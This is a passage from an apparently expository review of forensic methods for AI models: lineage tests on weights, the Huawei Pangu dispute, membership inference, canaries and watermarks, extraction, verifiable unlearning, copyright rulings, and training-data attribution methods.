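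The examiner pairs each neuron in one model with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize total similarity. If the models are related, most neurons pair with the one in the same position. In unrelated models with only three neurons each, all three would pair this way one time in six. Meta's open model Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 hidden layers, so a match across the whole model can't plausibly be luck. Zhu and colleagues measure the agreement in positions with Spearman's ρ, convert it to a p-value with the same formula as in the order test, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

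The test covered 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, which gave 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, many of them too small for a 64-bit number to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 had used. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

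The test detects shared starting weights, not shared data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, but with different starting weights and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a connection. For the same reason, a new model trained to imitate another's outputs (distillation) counts as independent, so a developer could rely heavily on another company's model without the test detecting it.

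Reordering the neurons of a copied model also defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues built another that doesn't depend on their order. In many current language models, each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights. The examiner pairs up the two models' neurons twice, each time using their responses through a different set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings should agree even if the neurons have been reordered.

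Zhu and colleagues can't prove that this second test gives exact p-values. But for the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. The test also works for models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had supplied the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares a quantity that stays the same when neurons are reordered. In the earlier two-neuron network, 3·σ(2x) + 5·σ(x − 1), multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 3·2 + 5·1 = 11. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change this sum either. In a larger network, the corresponding quantity is a matrix, the product of a block's outgoing and incoming weights.

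Their test applies to residual networks, including transformers, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Training produces a similar pattern along the diagonal of these matrices even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry. If a matrix has the rows (−5, 1) and (2, −3), the average is −4 and the rows become (−1, 1) and (2, 1). They then scale the result and call it a "centered residual signature". The lineage score is the average similarity between the signatures of matching blocks, with 1 for identical signatures and about 0 for unrelated ones.

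In small versions of GPT-2, the score separated related and unrelated models completely. It was at least 0.855 for related models, even after Thakur and Khoury had set 70% of the weights to zero. For separately trained and distilled models it was at most 0.004. They then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models that have the same depth and width or nearly so:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (fine-tuned from Llama 2) | 0.996 |
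| Llama 2 7B Chat (fine-tuned from Llama 2) | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama 7B (Llama 2 with much further training) | 0.336 |
| Seven separately trained models | −0.00005 to 0.0004 |

The gap is very large, but the formal guarantee is weak. The method declares two models related if their score is higher than every score from a set of models known to be unrelated. With seven unrelated models, this guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm is at most one in eight. Zhu and colleagues' first test doesn't need a comparison set, because its p-value is based on the interchangeability of neurons.

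The score is also the same whichever model comes first, so it can't be used to identify the parent. Both models could descend from a third, and release dates or other records would be needed to determine how they are related. Deliberate tampering can also weaken the trace. In one small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score to the detection threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance.

### The dispute over Pangu

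In July 2025, a claim about the lineage of a model from the Chinese company Huawei led to a public dispute. Huawei had released the model, Pangu Pro MoE, on 30 June (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). It is a "mixture of experts", a network in which each token passes through only some of many parallel parts. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch. It argued that Huawei had used "upcycling", which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

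Their evidence came from the attention layers, which let a language model use information from earlier tokens. Each layer has four main weight matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave each model four sequences, with one number per layer. They then correlated the sequences of different models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

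Yoon and colleagues also checked the method on known cases. The sequences stayed very similar after developers fine-tuned a model and after Alibaba upcycled one of its own. As further evidence, a report by zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost mentions that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though copies remained available.

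The copyright notice supports the claim that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse code and still train new weights. The correlations are more direct evidence about the weights, and 0.927 is unusually high. But the method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number. Models with similar designs and training settings could develop similar patterns across their layers without sharing any starting weights. The paper's comparisons suggest this happens to some extent, because models from different companies often had clearly positive correlations. Within the Qwen family, correlations reached about 0.9.

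*Who Built This Model?* (2026), which presents another lineage test, reports that a method abbreviated as PDF gives high similarity scores even to models of independent origin. This may be the "parameter distribution fingerprinting" of Yoon and colleagues, since the initials match. If so, a high score is much weaker evidence of shared lineage than they suggested.

The published correlations therefore justify suspicion but don't prove that Huawei copied the model. The second test of Zhu and colleagues could provide better evidence because it compares individual neurons and allows for different architectures. It can be run because both companies released their weights. A clear match would be hard to explain by similar design, but a missing match would be less conclusive. Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times the further training that Llemma received, and nobody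 knows whether the trace of a parent model would survive that much training.

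## Can anyone prove that a given work was, or was not, used in training?

Most disputes over training data concern particular works, not a parent model. An author may want to know whether a company trained on her novel, or the company may want to show that it didn't. It is sometimes possible to prove that a work was used, mainly when the model can recite it or the owner hid a random mark in it before publication. No known method can prove from the weights alone that a work wasn't used, because a model that learned very little from a work looks much like one that was never trained on it.

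### Membership inference and false accusations

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the example and flags the example as used if the loss is below a threshold. This works badly for text, because a cliché has a low loss in any language model and a table of random digits has a high one. Better versions correct for this by training extra models, half with the example and half without, and checking which half the model under test resembles more.

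Even so, a single work often leaves only a faint trace, as did the passage that Jing Huang inserted into the training of OLMo 2 7B, and any such test will sometimes flag a work that the developer never used. The share of unused works that it flags is its false-positive rate. If that rate is 1% and a publisher tests 10,000 unused works, the test will wrongly flag about 100 of them. If the publisher also tests 100 works that the developer did use, and the test detects half of those, about two-thirds of the publisher's 150 accusations will be false.

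The total can be more informative than any single result. If the test flagged 300 of 10,000 works when about 100 would be expected by chance, the publisher would have good evidence that the developer had used some of them, but wouldn't know which ones. All these calculations assume that the publisher knows the false-positive rate.

### Why nobody knows the false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can know this rate for a large commercial model. To define it, they imagine a developer who has collected a dataset that includes the work x, and who flips a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags x when the developer has removed it:

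FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the model was trained without x]

The probability is over everything random in the training run. To measure it, someone would have to train many models the same way as the real one, but without x. Researchers do this with small models and known datasets. An outsider who suspects a commercial model was trained on x doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and repeating the run even once would be extremely expensive.

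The publisher needs to know how often the test would flag its work, x, across models trained without x. A common shortcut is to run the test on a single model, using many works that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data were collected, and count how many the test flags. The two rates can be very different. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all training runs without x would give it a loss of 0 by chance and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unused work always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would then have a false-positive rate of 50% for x, but the shortcut would put it at zero.

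Later articles also mention new events and names, which are harder for a model to predict whether or not it trained on the earlier articles. To reduce this difference, other researchers have compared only works from just before and just after the cut-off date, using scientific papers and the model OpenLLaMA. This limits the test to works from a few weeks. The developer may also have collected the papers long before the official cut-off, in which case the training data would contain none of the papers being compared, even if it contained many older ones.

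An author could instead compare how well the model predicts the published text and unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues show why this can fail even under ideal conditions. If J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, she might just as well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data, the model would still predict the published text better than the Osborne version, because it would have been trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. This has the same problem, because a model could learn to do that from a book's Wikipedia page.

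The error rate can also be far higher for some works than for others. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu looked at unused examples that closely resembled the ones a test had correctly flagged. The test often flagged these too, at up to several thousand times its overall false-positive rate. If the overall rate were 0.01%, a rate 3,000 times higher would be 30%.

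Rezaei and Liu describe how this could happen in court. An investigator presents a list of flagged examples and a low overall error rate. The accused company then collects similar examples that everyone agrees it didn't use, for instance because they are newer than the model, and asks the judge to run the test on those. The company doesn't need to know how the test works. Forensic scientists have had similar trouble matching bullets to guns. The false-positive rate was 0.02% in one kind of study, where the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5% in a study that didn't guarantee this.

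A newspaper article's neighbours would be other papers' reports of the same event. A flagged article might therefore show only that the developer had trained on some coverage of that event. Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership inference can guide an investigation but shouldn't be the sole basis for a prosecution.

A positive result can still be useful in a civil case, where the claimant usually has to show only that the work was more likely than not used in training. The result may add something to other evidence, but nobody can say how much.

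### Random marks

The order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues has a known error rate because the developer shuffled the data. The owner of a work can also make a test with a known error rate possible by adding something random to the work before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code, where a program that collects web pages would pick it up but readers wouldn't see it. Such a planted string is called a canary.

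The owner later computes the model's loss on the true number and on the other numbers that could have been drawn, and ranks them. If the model never saw the canary, the true number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. With N possible numbers, the chance that it is among the k with the lowest loss is at most

k/N

This holds however the model behaves, because the owner picked one number at random and at most k numbers can be in the first k places. The test requires no retraining. With a billion possible numbers, the chance that an unused work's number lands in the first 1,000 is at most one in a million. A publisher who applied that standard to 10,000 unused articles would expect at most 0.01 false accusations instead of 100.

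The owner must draw the number at random and be able to show that the draw took place before the model was trained. Otherwise, the owner could search for a number to which the model happens to assign a high probability and claim to have planted it. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the number before training would prevent this. A canary also doesn't help with works that are already online without one.

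A missing trace is only weak evidence that the developer didn't train on the article, because the developer may have removed hidden text when cleaning the data, or the canary may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorize it. A positive result would show that the developer trained on the article, but not that it took the article from the publisher's site, because another website may have copied the page together with its code.

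Watermarking spreads the random mark over the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the program that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, and the owner can detect it by counting green tokens in the model's output. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a watermarked text had 28 green tokens where human writing would have had about 9, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. As with canaries, chance is a poor explanation because a model that never saw the text should not favour words picked by a random key.

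Watermarks have practical drawbacks, however. A novelist would have to let a program alter her wording. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but 5% of Pythia-160M's training text would be 15 billion tokens, far more than any author writes.

### When the model recites the work

For existing works, the best evidence is usually extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. The New York Times relied on it when suing OpenAI. Given the opening of an article about Russian bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan, ChatGPT continued with the article's own words.

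Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as another ranking test, in which the true text has to come first among all plausible continuations. If all of these were equally likely in advance, a model that had never seen the text would produce it with a probability of at most about

(number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long and the writer had two equally plausible choices at each token. There are then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations, and the chance of hitting the right one by luck in a million prompts is about one in a billion. Real continuations are not equally likely, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but a long, distinctive passage produced in response to a short prompt is very hard to explain by luck. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, and neither does repeating text from the prompt.

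Models vary greatly in how often they can reproduce works from their training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the novel's first few words, it could produce almost the whole book nearly word for word.

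Models also retain more than they repeat exactly. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper cite three studies from 2026 in which models sometimes produced near-verbatim copies even of works that couldn't be extracted exactly. One of those studies extracted books from commercial models.

The Osborne problem doesn't arise for a whole novel, because no number of reviews and fan sites would teach a model every sentence in order. It could arise for a famous paragraph that hundreds of websites quote. Even if a model recites the whole novel, that doesn't show whether the developer trained it on a purchased copy, a pirated one or one that someone else had posted online.

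The tester also has to make sure that the recited text comes from the weights. Many chatbots can search the web while they answer, so a chatbot that recites a news article may have just fetched it. With an open-weight model, the tester can rule this out by running the model offline.

Failing to extract a work is much weaker evidence. Most models don't memorise most books, so a developer can't prove that it left a book out by showing that the model can't recite it.

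### Can a developer answer with another record?

A developer who has kept a training record might try to answer an accusation by presenting a different record, in which other data replace the disputed example wherever it occurred. Kong and colleagues consider the case where a membership test has correctly identified the example as training data. They call the substitute record a "proof of repudiation" because it is meant to show that the developer could feasibly have obtained the same model without the example. In their experiments, they could produce one for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They think this is enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

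An examiner with suitable hardware would often reject such a record, because substitution usually causes errors well above those from honest reproduction. A record that passes shows that the weights could have arisen without the example, up to a small error at each step, but it doesn't prove that they did.

A membership test already allows for the possibility that a model it flags was trained without the example. A false-positive rate of 1% means that one in a hundred training runs without the example would produce a model that the test flags. An alternative record describes at best one such run, which nobody carried out. It doesn't make these runs any more common, so it gives no reason to think the test is less accurate.

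Whether the alternative record should change a judge's mind depends on how easily a developer who had used the example could have produced it. Suppose the judge starts out thinking use and non-use are equally likely, and the test flags 20% of used examples and 1% of unused ones. A flag then makes use 20 times as likely as non-use, a probability of about 95%. If a developer who had used the example could produce the alternative record just as easily as one who hadn't, the record doesn't change that probability.

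Kong and colleagues are right that an accuser can't claim absolute certainty, but their result weakens the developer's position more. A developer who never used a work has a genuine training record without it. If false records of this kind are easy to make and hard to detect, a court has little reason to trust the genuine one. The developer would need to show that the record existed before the accusation.

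The strongest accusations are also the hardest to refute this way. Kong and colleagues could not produce valid records for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data, and Rezaei and Liu note that, in standard datasets, the examples that membership tests identify most reliably are often outliers. A model's recitation of a novel is even harder to explain away. An alternative record might pass an examination of every step, but if someone actually trained a model from scratch on substitutes without the novel, there would be no reason to expect the model to recite it.

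### Proving that a developer has deleted something

A claim of non-use can also be a developer's promise to remove someone's data from an existing model, which is called machine unlearning. The straightforward method is to train a new model without the data. To save computation, a developer can split the data into parts, train a separate network on each part and combine their predictions, so that a deletion requires retraining only one network. Approximate methods change the existing weights directly, for example by subtracting the updates that the developer recorded for the batches containing the data.

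Researchers often judge approximate methods by how close the altered weights are to those of a model that never saw the data. Thudi and colleagues object that the weights can be close, or even identical, when nothing has been deleted. Suppose a developer trained the one-weight model on 1, 2 and 3, with the whole dataset in every batch, and the person who supplied the 2 asks the developer to remove it. Retraining on 1 and 3 gives the same weight because the average is unchanged. An examiner therefore couldn't tell whether the developer had retrained the model or ignored the request.

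Thudi and colleagues compare the situation to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from two friends. If the friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can return an unused one from the other friend and leave the castle unchanged. They conclude that whether data has been deleted depends on the procedure the developer followed, not on the weights. The developer has to use a procedure that removes the data's influence and give outsiders evidence that it did so.

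The weights can still show that a deletion failed. If a model recites a passage that its developer claims to have removed, either the claim is false or the passage was also in the remaining data. Unusual examples also leave larger differences than the 2 in this case. But a model may pass every such check either because its developer deleted the data or because the data had left little trace to begin with.

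*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes up the suggestion that developers should prove which procedure they ran. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the dataset and the model, called commitments. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains the model without it, publishes a commitment to the new weights, and proves that they result from the prescribed calculations on the reduced dataset. The developer doesn't have to publish the data or the weights.

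To exclude data, Wang and colleagues add to the calculation a hidden table of zeros and ones, each of which switches one piece of data on or off. The dataset itself can therefore stay unchanged, and outsiders don't learn which items the developer removed or how many. The table can also exclude parts of examples. If someone asks for their face to be removed from a set of photographs, the developer can exclude just the pixels that show it and keep using the rest of each picture.

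Even with a proof that the calculations are correct, a dishonest developer could choose new batches whose updates imitate those of the deleted data. zkUnlearner makes this very unlikely by picking the batches with a verifiable random function. The function's outputs look random, and anyone can check that the developer computed them correctly and didn't choose them.

Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a close copy of the deleted item. Wang and colleagues therefore require the developer to prove how similar each example's update is to the deleted item's, and flag examples whose updates are too similar. But a flag doesn't show whether the copy should also be deleted, since it may belong to another person who is happy for the developer to use it.

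The scheme also requires cooperation from the start. The person's data must be in a dataset the developer has already committed to, and the person has to tell the developer which items to remove. It can't help a newspaper that suspects a company of secretly collecting its articles. The proof applies only to the new model, so it can't show that the developer has stopped using the old one.

### What courts and regulators have relied on

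In the main American cases, the dispute has not been over whether the works were used in training. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending in the United States. According to Lemley and Cooper, defendants in the cases about training concede that their training data contained copies of the works, but argue that this was "fair use", which needs no permission. (Lemley has represented some of these defendants.) Judges accepted that argument in 2025 in cases against Anthropic and Meta. In September 2026, the parties in the combined cases against OpenAI asked a federal judge in Manhattan to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge had not yet taken up the question in November. The evidence of use in these cases comes from the companies' admissions or files, so nobody has had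 to infer the training data from the weights.

American courts have not yet decided whether the weights contain copies. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to be more practical and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, which would make outputs the decisive evidence.

A German court has already inferred from a model's outputs that its weights contained copyrighted text. GEMA, which represents composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed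 in the models". Obtaining them had not required deceptive prompting, and the court did not think it needed to decide how memorisation works in detail.

This inference is sound for text that a model recites readily. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, token probabilities in memorised text were often close to 100%. If a model gives each of 50 successive tokens a probability of 99%, it will recite the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 5% per token, which is typical for unfamiliar text, the chance is about 10⁻⁶⁵.

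The court also accepted that developers can't easily remove data from a trained model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists output filters, licences and retraining as possible ways to comply. A filter would remove the evidence by stopping the chatbot from printing the lyrics, but the lyrics would remain in the weights. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

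A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a case Getty Images brought against its developer, Stability AI. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty had argued that a model can be an "infringing copy" if making it would have infringed copyright, and had not argued that the model stored its pictures. The ruling therefore depended on the meaning of a legal term rather than on a contested examination of the weights. Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

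During the trial, Getty had also dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). Where a model was trained is a legally relevant part of its history, but its weights hold no known trace of the location.

In the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the claim about training may fail for lack of evidence. The Hungarian publisher Like Company alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on 3 November not to answer the two questions about training. One reason was that nothing supported the assumption that Google had used the articles in training. The other was that training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers. Szpunar accepted that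 the chatbot had presumably used the articles in its answers, but those answers were not evidence of training because Gemini can collect information from the web in real time (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The opinion doesn't bind the Court.

Data-protection law puts more of the burden on the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased (Article 17), and requires whoever controls the data to be able to demonstrate compliance with its principles (Article 5). The regulation has no specific rule for trained models. If Thudi and colleagues are right, a developer can't demonstrate compliance by pointing to the weights and has to rely on records of what it did.

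The EU's AI Act also relies on what companies report. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training (Article 53). Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and could list the main datasets. An author may learn from the summary that a developer used a certain collection of books. But if the summary names only a large web crawl, a newspaper can't tell whether a particular article was in the crawl, or whether the developer filtered it out before training.

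## Can a behaviour be traced to particular training data?

Even a complete list of the training data doesn't show which documents are responsible for something the model does. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer will want to know which documents to remove, and an injured patient's lawyer may want to know who wrote them. Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. With a full training record, current methods can be very accurate over short stretches of training. They are much less reliable for a whole pretraining run, or for someone who has only the final weights.

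### Cause and resemblance

Suppose a chatbot wrongly says a drug is safe in pregnancy, and a web page in its training data makes the same claim. Perhaps this model would have answered correctly if the developer had run the same training without the page. Perhaps removing the page would make the wrong answer less common on average, over many training runs with different seeds and data orders. Or perhaps the page merely resembles the answer, because a thousand other pages made the same claim and the model would have learned it anyway.

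*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "contributive" attribution, which concerns how data shaped a behaviour, from "corroborative" attribution, which finds sources that support what a model wrote. A search engine can find supporting sources, but they may have contributed little to the answer, and documents that don't support the answer can still have shaped it. The paper cites research on tracing facts in which influential examples didn't state the fact in question. For instance, a list of novelists born in Paris could make a model more likely to answer "Paris" when asked where a novelist who isn't on the list was born.

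This distinction is easy to miss when testing a method. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, generated pictures that combined a subject, a style and a background. In one test, they counted an attribution as correct if it pointed to training images with the same subject, style or background. This is reasonable if similar images are the main cause of a picture, but a method that only looked for similar images would also score well.

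### Leaving an example out

The standard definition of an example's effect compares a training run that includes the example with one that doesn't. Let z be the training example and v a test text that represents the behaviour, such as the wrong answer about the drug. Write w for the final weights after training on all the data, and w₋z for the final weights after training on everything except z. The leave-one-out effect is

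LOO(z, v) = L(w₋z, v) − L(w, v)

where L(w, v) is the loss on v, as before. A positive value means that the model predicts v less well without z, so z made the behaviour more likely. Measuring this for all 146 million training sequences of Pythia-160M would take 146 million more training runs.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), they come from work in robust statistics by Hampel in 1974. The idea is to calculate how the model would respond if z counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolate to leaving it out. If training has reached the lowest point of the average loss, the estimate is

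LOO(z, v) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(w, v)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(w, z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(w, z) and ∇L(w, v) are the gradients of the loss for the training example z and the test text v at the final weights w. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the average training gradient changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The product (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(w, z) estimates how much each weight would change if the model were trained without z. Multiplying each entry of this product by the matching entry of ∇L(w, v) and adding up the results gives the estimated change in the loss on v. The symbol ᵀ stands for this multiplying and adding.

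In the one-weight model, suppose that 100 training targets average 2 and one of them is 12. Training settles at w = 2, and H is 1. The gradient for the 12 is 2 − 12 = −10, so the formula predicts that removing it would lower w by 0.1. The true fall is 0.101. For a test target of 3, the gradient is −1, so the predicted rise in loss is 0.1, and the true rise is 0.106.

In large networks the Hessian is too big to compute, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. For Pythia-160M, that would be about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. The simplest methods leave it out and only compare the two gradients. TRAK first compresses the gradients at random to make the calculation manageable. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with smaller tables. Another problem, Li and colleagues point out, is that large models usually stop training before they reach the lowest loss,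 which the formula assumes they have reached.

### What the final weights can tell

The influence formula uses only the final weights and the examples, so it doesn't require a record of the training run. It does require the training data, or at least the documents suspected of causing the behaviour, so an outsider who has only an open-weight model can't use it.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) that such scores measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how much the example contributed. The one-weight model shows how much these can differ. If every training example is a 2, the weight moves from 0 to 2 and stays there. Every gradient is then zero, so every example scores zero, although the examples were the only reason the weight moved.

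Wei and colleagues propose checking the scores by training the finished model a little further, with and without the example, and comparing the results. They averaged over 100 random data orders because a single comparison depends heavily on the order. They used this standard to judge several methods on tables of data, photographs and short texts.

Methods that only compare gradients agreed well with the standard at first, but less well as further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never agreed as well as the simpler methods did at their best. Agreement was much weaker throughout for the image classifier and the language model BERT. Final-weight scores are therefore doubtful even as measures of sensitivity in the kinds of model people most want to investigate.

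### When the model saw the example

Two identical documents always get the same influence score, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end, but their real effects can be quite different. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.5, for example, the targets 3, 1 and 3 move the weight from 0 to 1.5, 1.25 and finally 2.125. Skipping the first target lowers the final weight by 0.375, while skipping the identical last target lowers it by 0.875.

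Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, therefore estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular step while leaving the rest of the run in place. For an example z in a batch of b examples at step t, the estimate is

(ηₜ/b) · ∇L(w_T, v)ᵀ · P · ∇L(wₜ, z)

where ηₜ is the learning rate at that step, wₜ the weights just before it and w_T the final weights. P is the product of the terms (I − ηₖHₖ) for all later steps k. Hₖ is the Hessian for the batch at step k, and I is the identity, which plays the role of the number 1. P describes how later training shrinks, enlarges or redirects the change that z made. In the example, each later step contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The first 3 has a gradient of −3, so its removal changes the weight by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−3) = −0.375, exactly the true value.

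Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile. Batches from a brief period at the very start of training most influenced how well the final model predicted new text. Influence then dropped sharply and stayed low through the early and middle part of training, before gradually rising towards the end. This is partly because later documents can make an earlier one redundant. If many documents on quantum computing follow the first one, leaving out the first makes little difference.

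The early peak is compatible with the fading traces that Kuditipudi and colleagues used to test data order. They measured how well a model predicts its training passages, whereas Wang and colleagues measured effects on other text. A batch can help set the direction of training without leaving a detectable memory of its wording.

This kind of attribution requires information from every training step. For the Pythia run, the compressed gradients took up about 170 gigabytes, which suggests around 17 terabytes for one pass through the whole Pile. The formula also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW.

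Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of removing single examples from single steps. The table gives the rank correlation, Spearman's ρ, between estimated and true effects. The ranges cover three learning rates for each model:

| Model and data | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
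|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Using the wrong formula for the training method made the estimates considerably worse, so an examiner needs to know the training settings as well as the data. Even the corrected formula did poorly at high learning rates, and in the MNIST experiments its errors also grew with the number of training steps that followed the example. The estimates are therefore likely to be worst for examples from the start of training, which Wang and colleagues found had the greatest influence.

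### Replaying the run

The most accurate method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), gives every training example a multiplier of 1 if the developer used the example normally or 0 if the developer left it out. It then calculates how the final loss on v would respond to a small change in each multiplier. The calculation works back through the entire run one update at a time, starting from the last, and adds up each example's effects through all the updates that followed it.

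At every step, the calculation needs the batch, the weights and any running averages kept during training. Storing all of these would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, explains that the method instead saves a few checkpoints and reruns the updates between them when it needs an intermediate state. The examiner must therefore have a nearly complete training record and be able to repeat the computation closely.

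Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by leaving out a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same seed and data order, and repeating this for many random selections. They then ranked the selections by predicted and by actual loss. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also tested Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The correlation for Gemma-2B was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

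These results are impressive, but each test example needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For 500 examples, that is equivalent to 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation by combining many examples in one replay and estimating their separate results afterwards. With 50 replays for 500 examples, the correlation was 0.34 for an image classifier and 0.39 for a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 when each example had its own replay.

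The method also requires "smooth" training, in which a small change to an example's multiplier has a small and steady effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, as Dixit and colleagues' two-valley loss illustrates. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training avoids the problem, but then the earliest data get no score.

Behaviour is harder to trace to training data when the training run is long. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but the researchers kept adding and then multiplying for the test. They tried to attribute an 86-million-weight model's performance on the test problems to 512-token blocks of training data across all 30,518 training steps.

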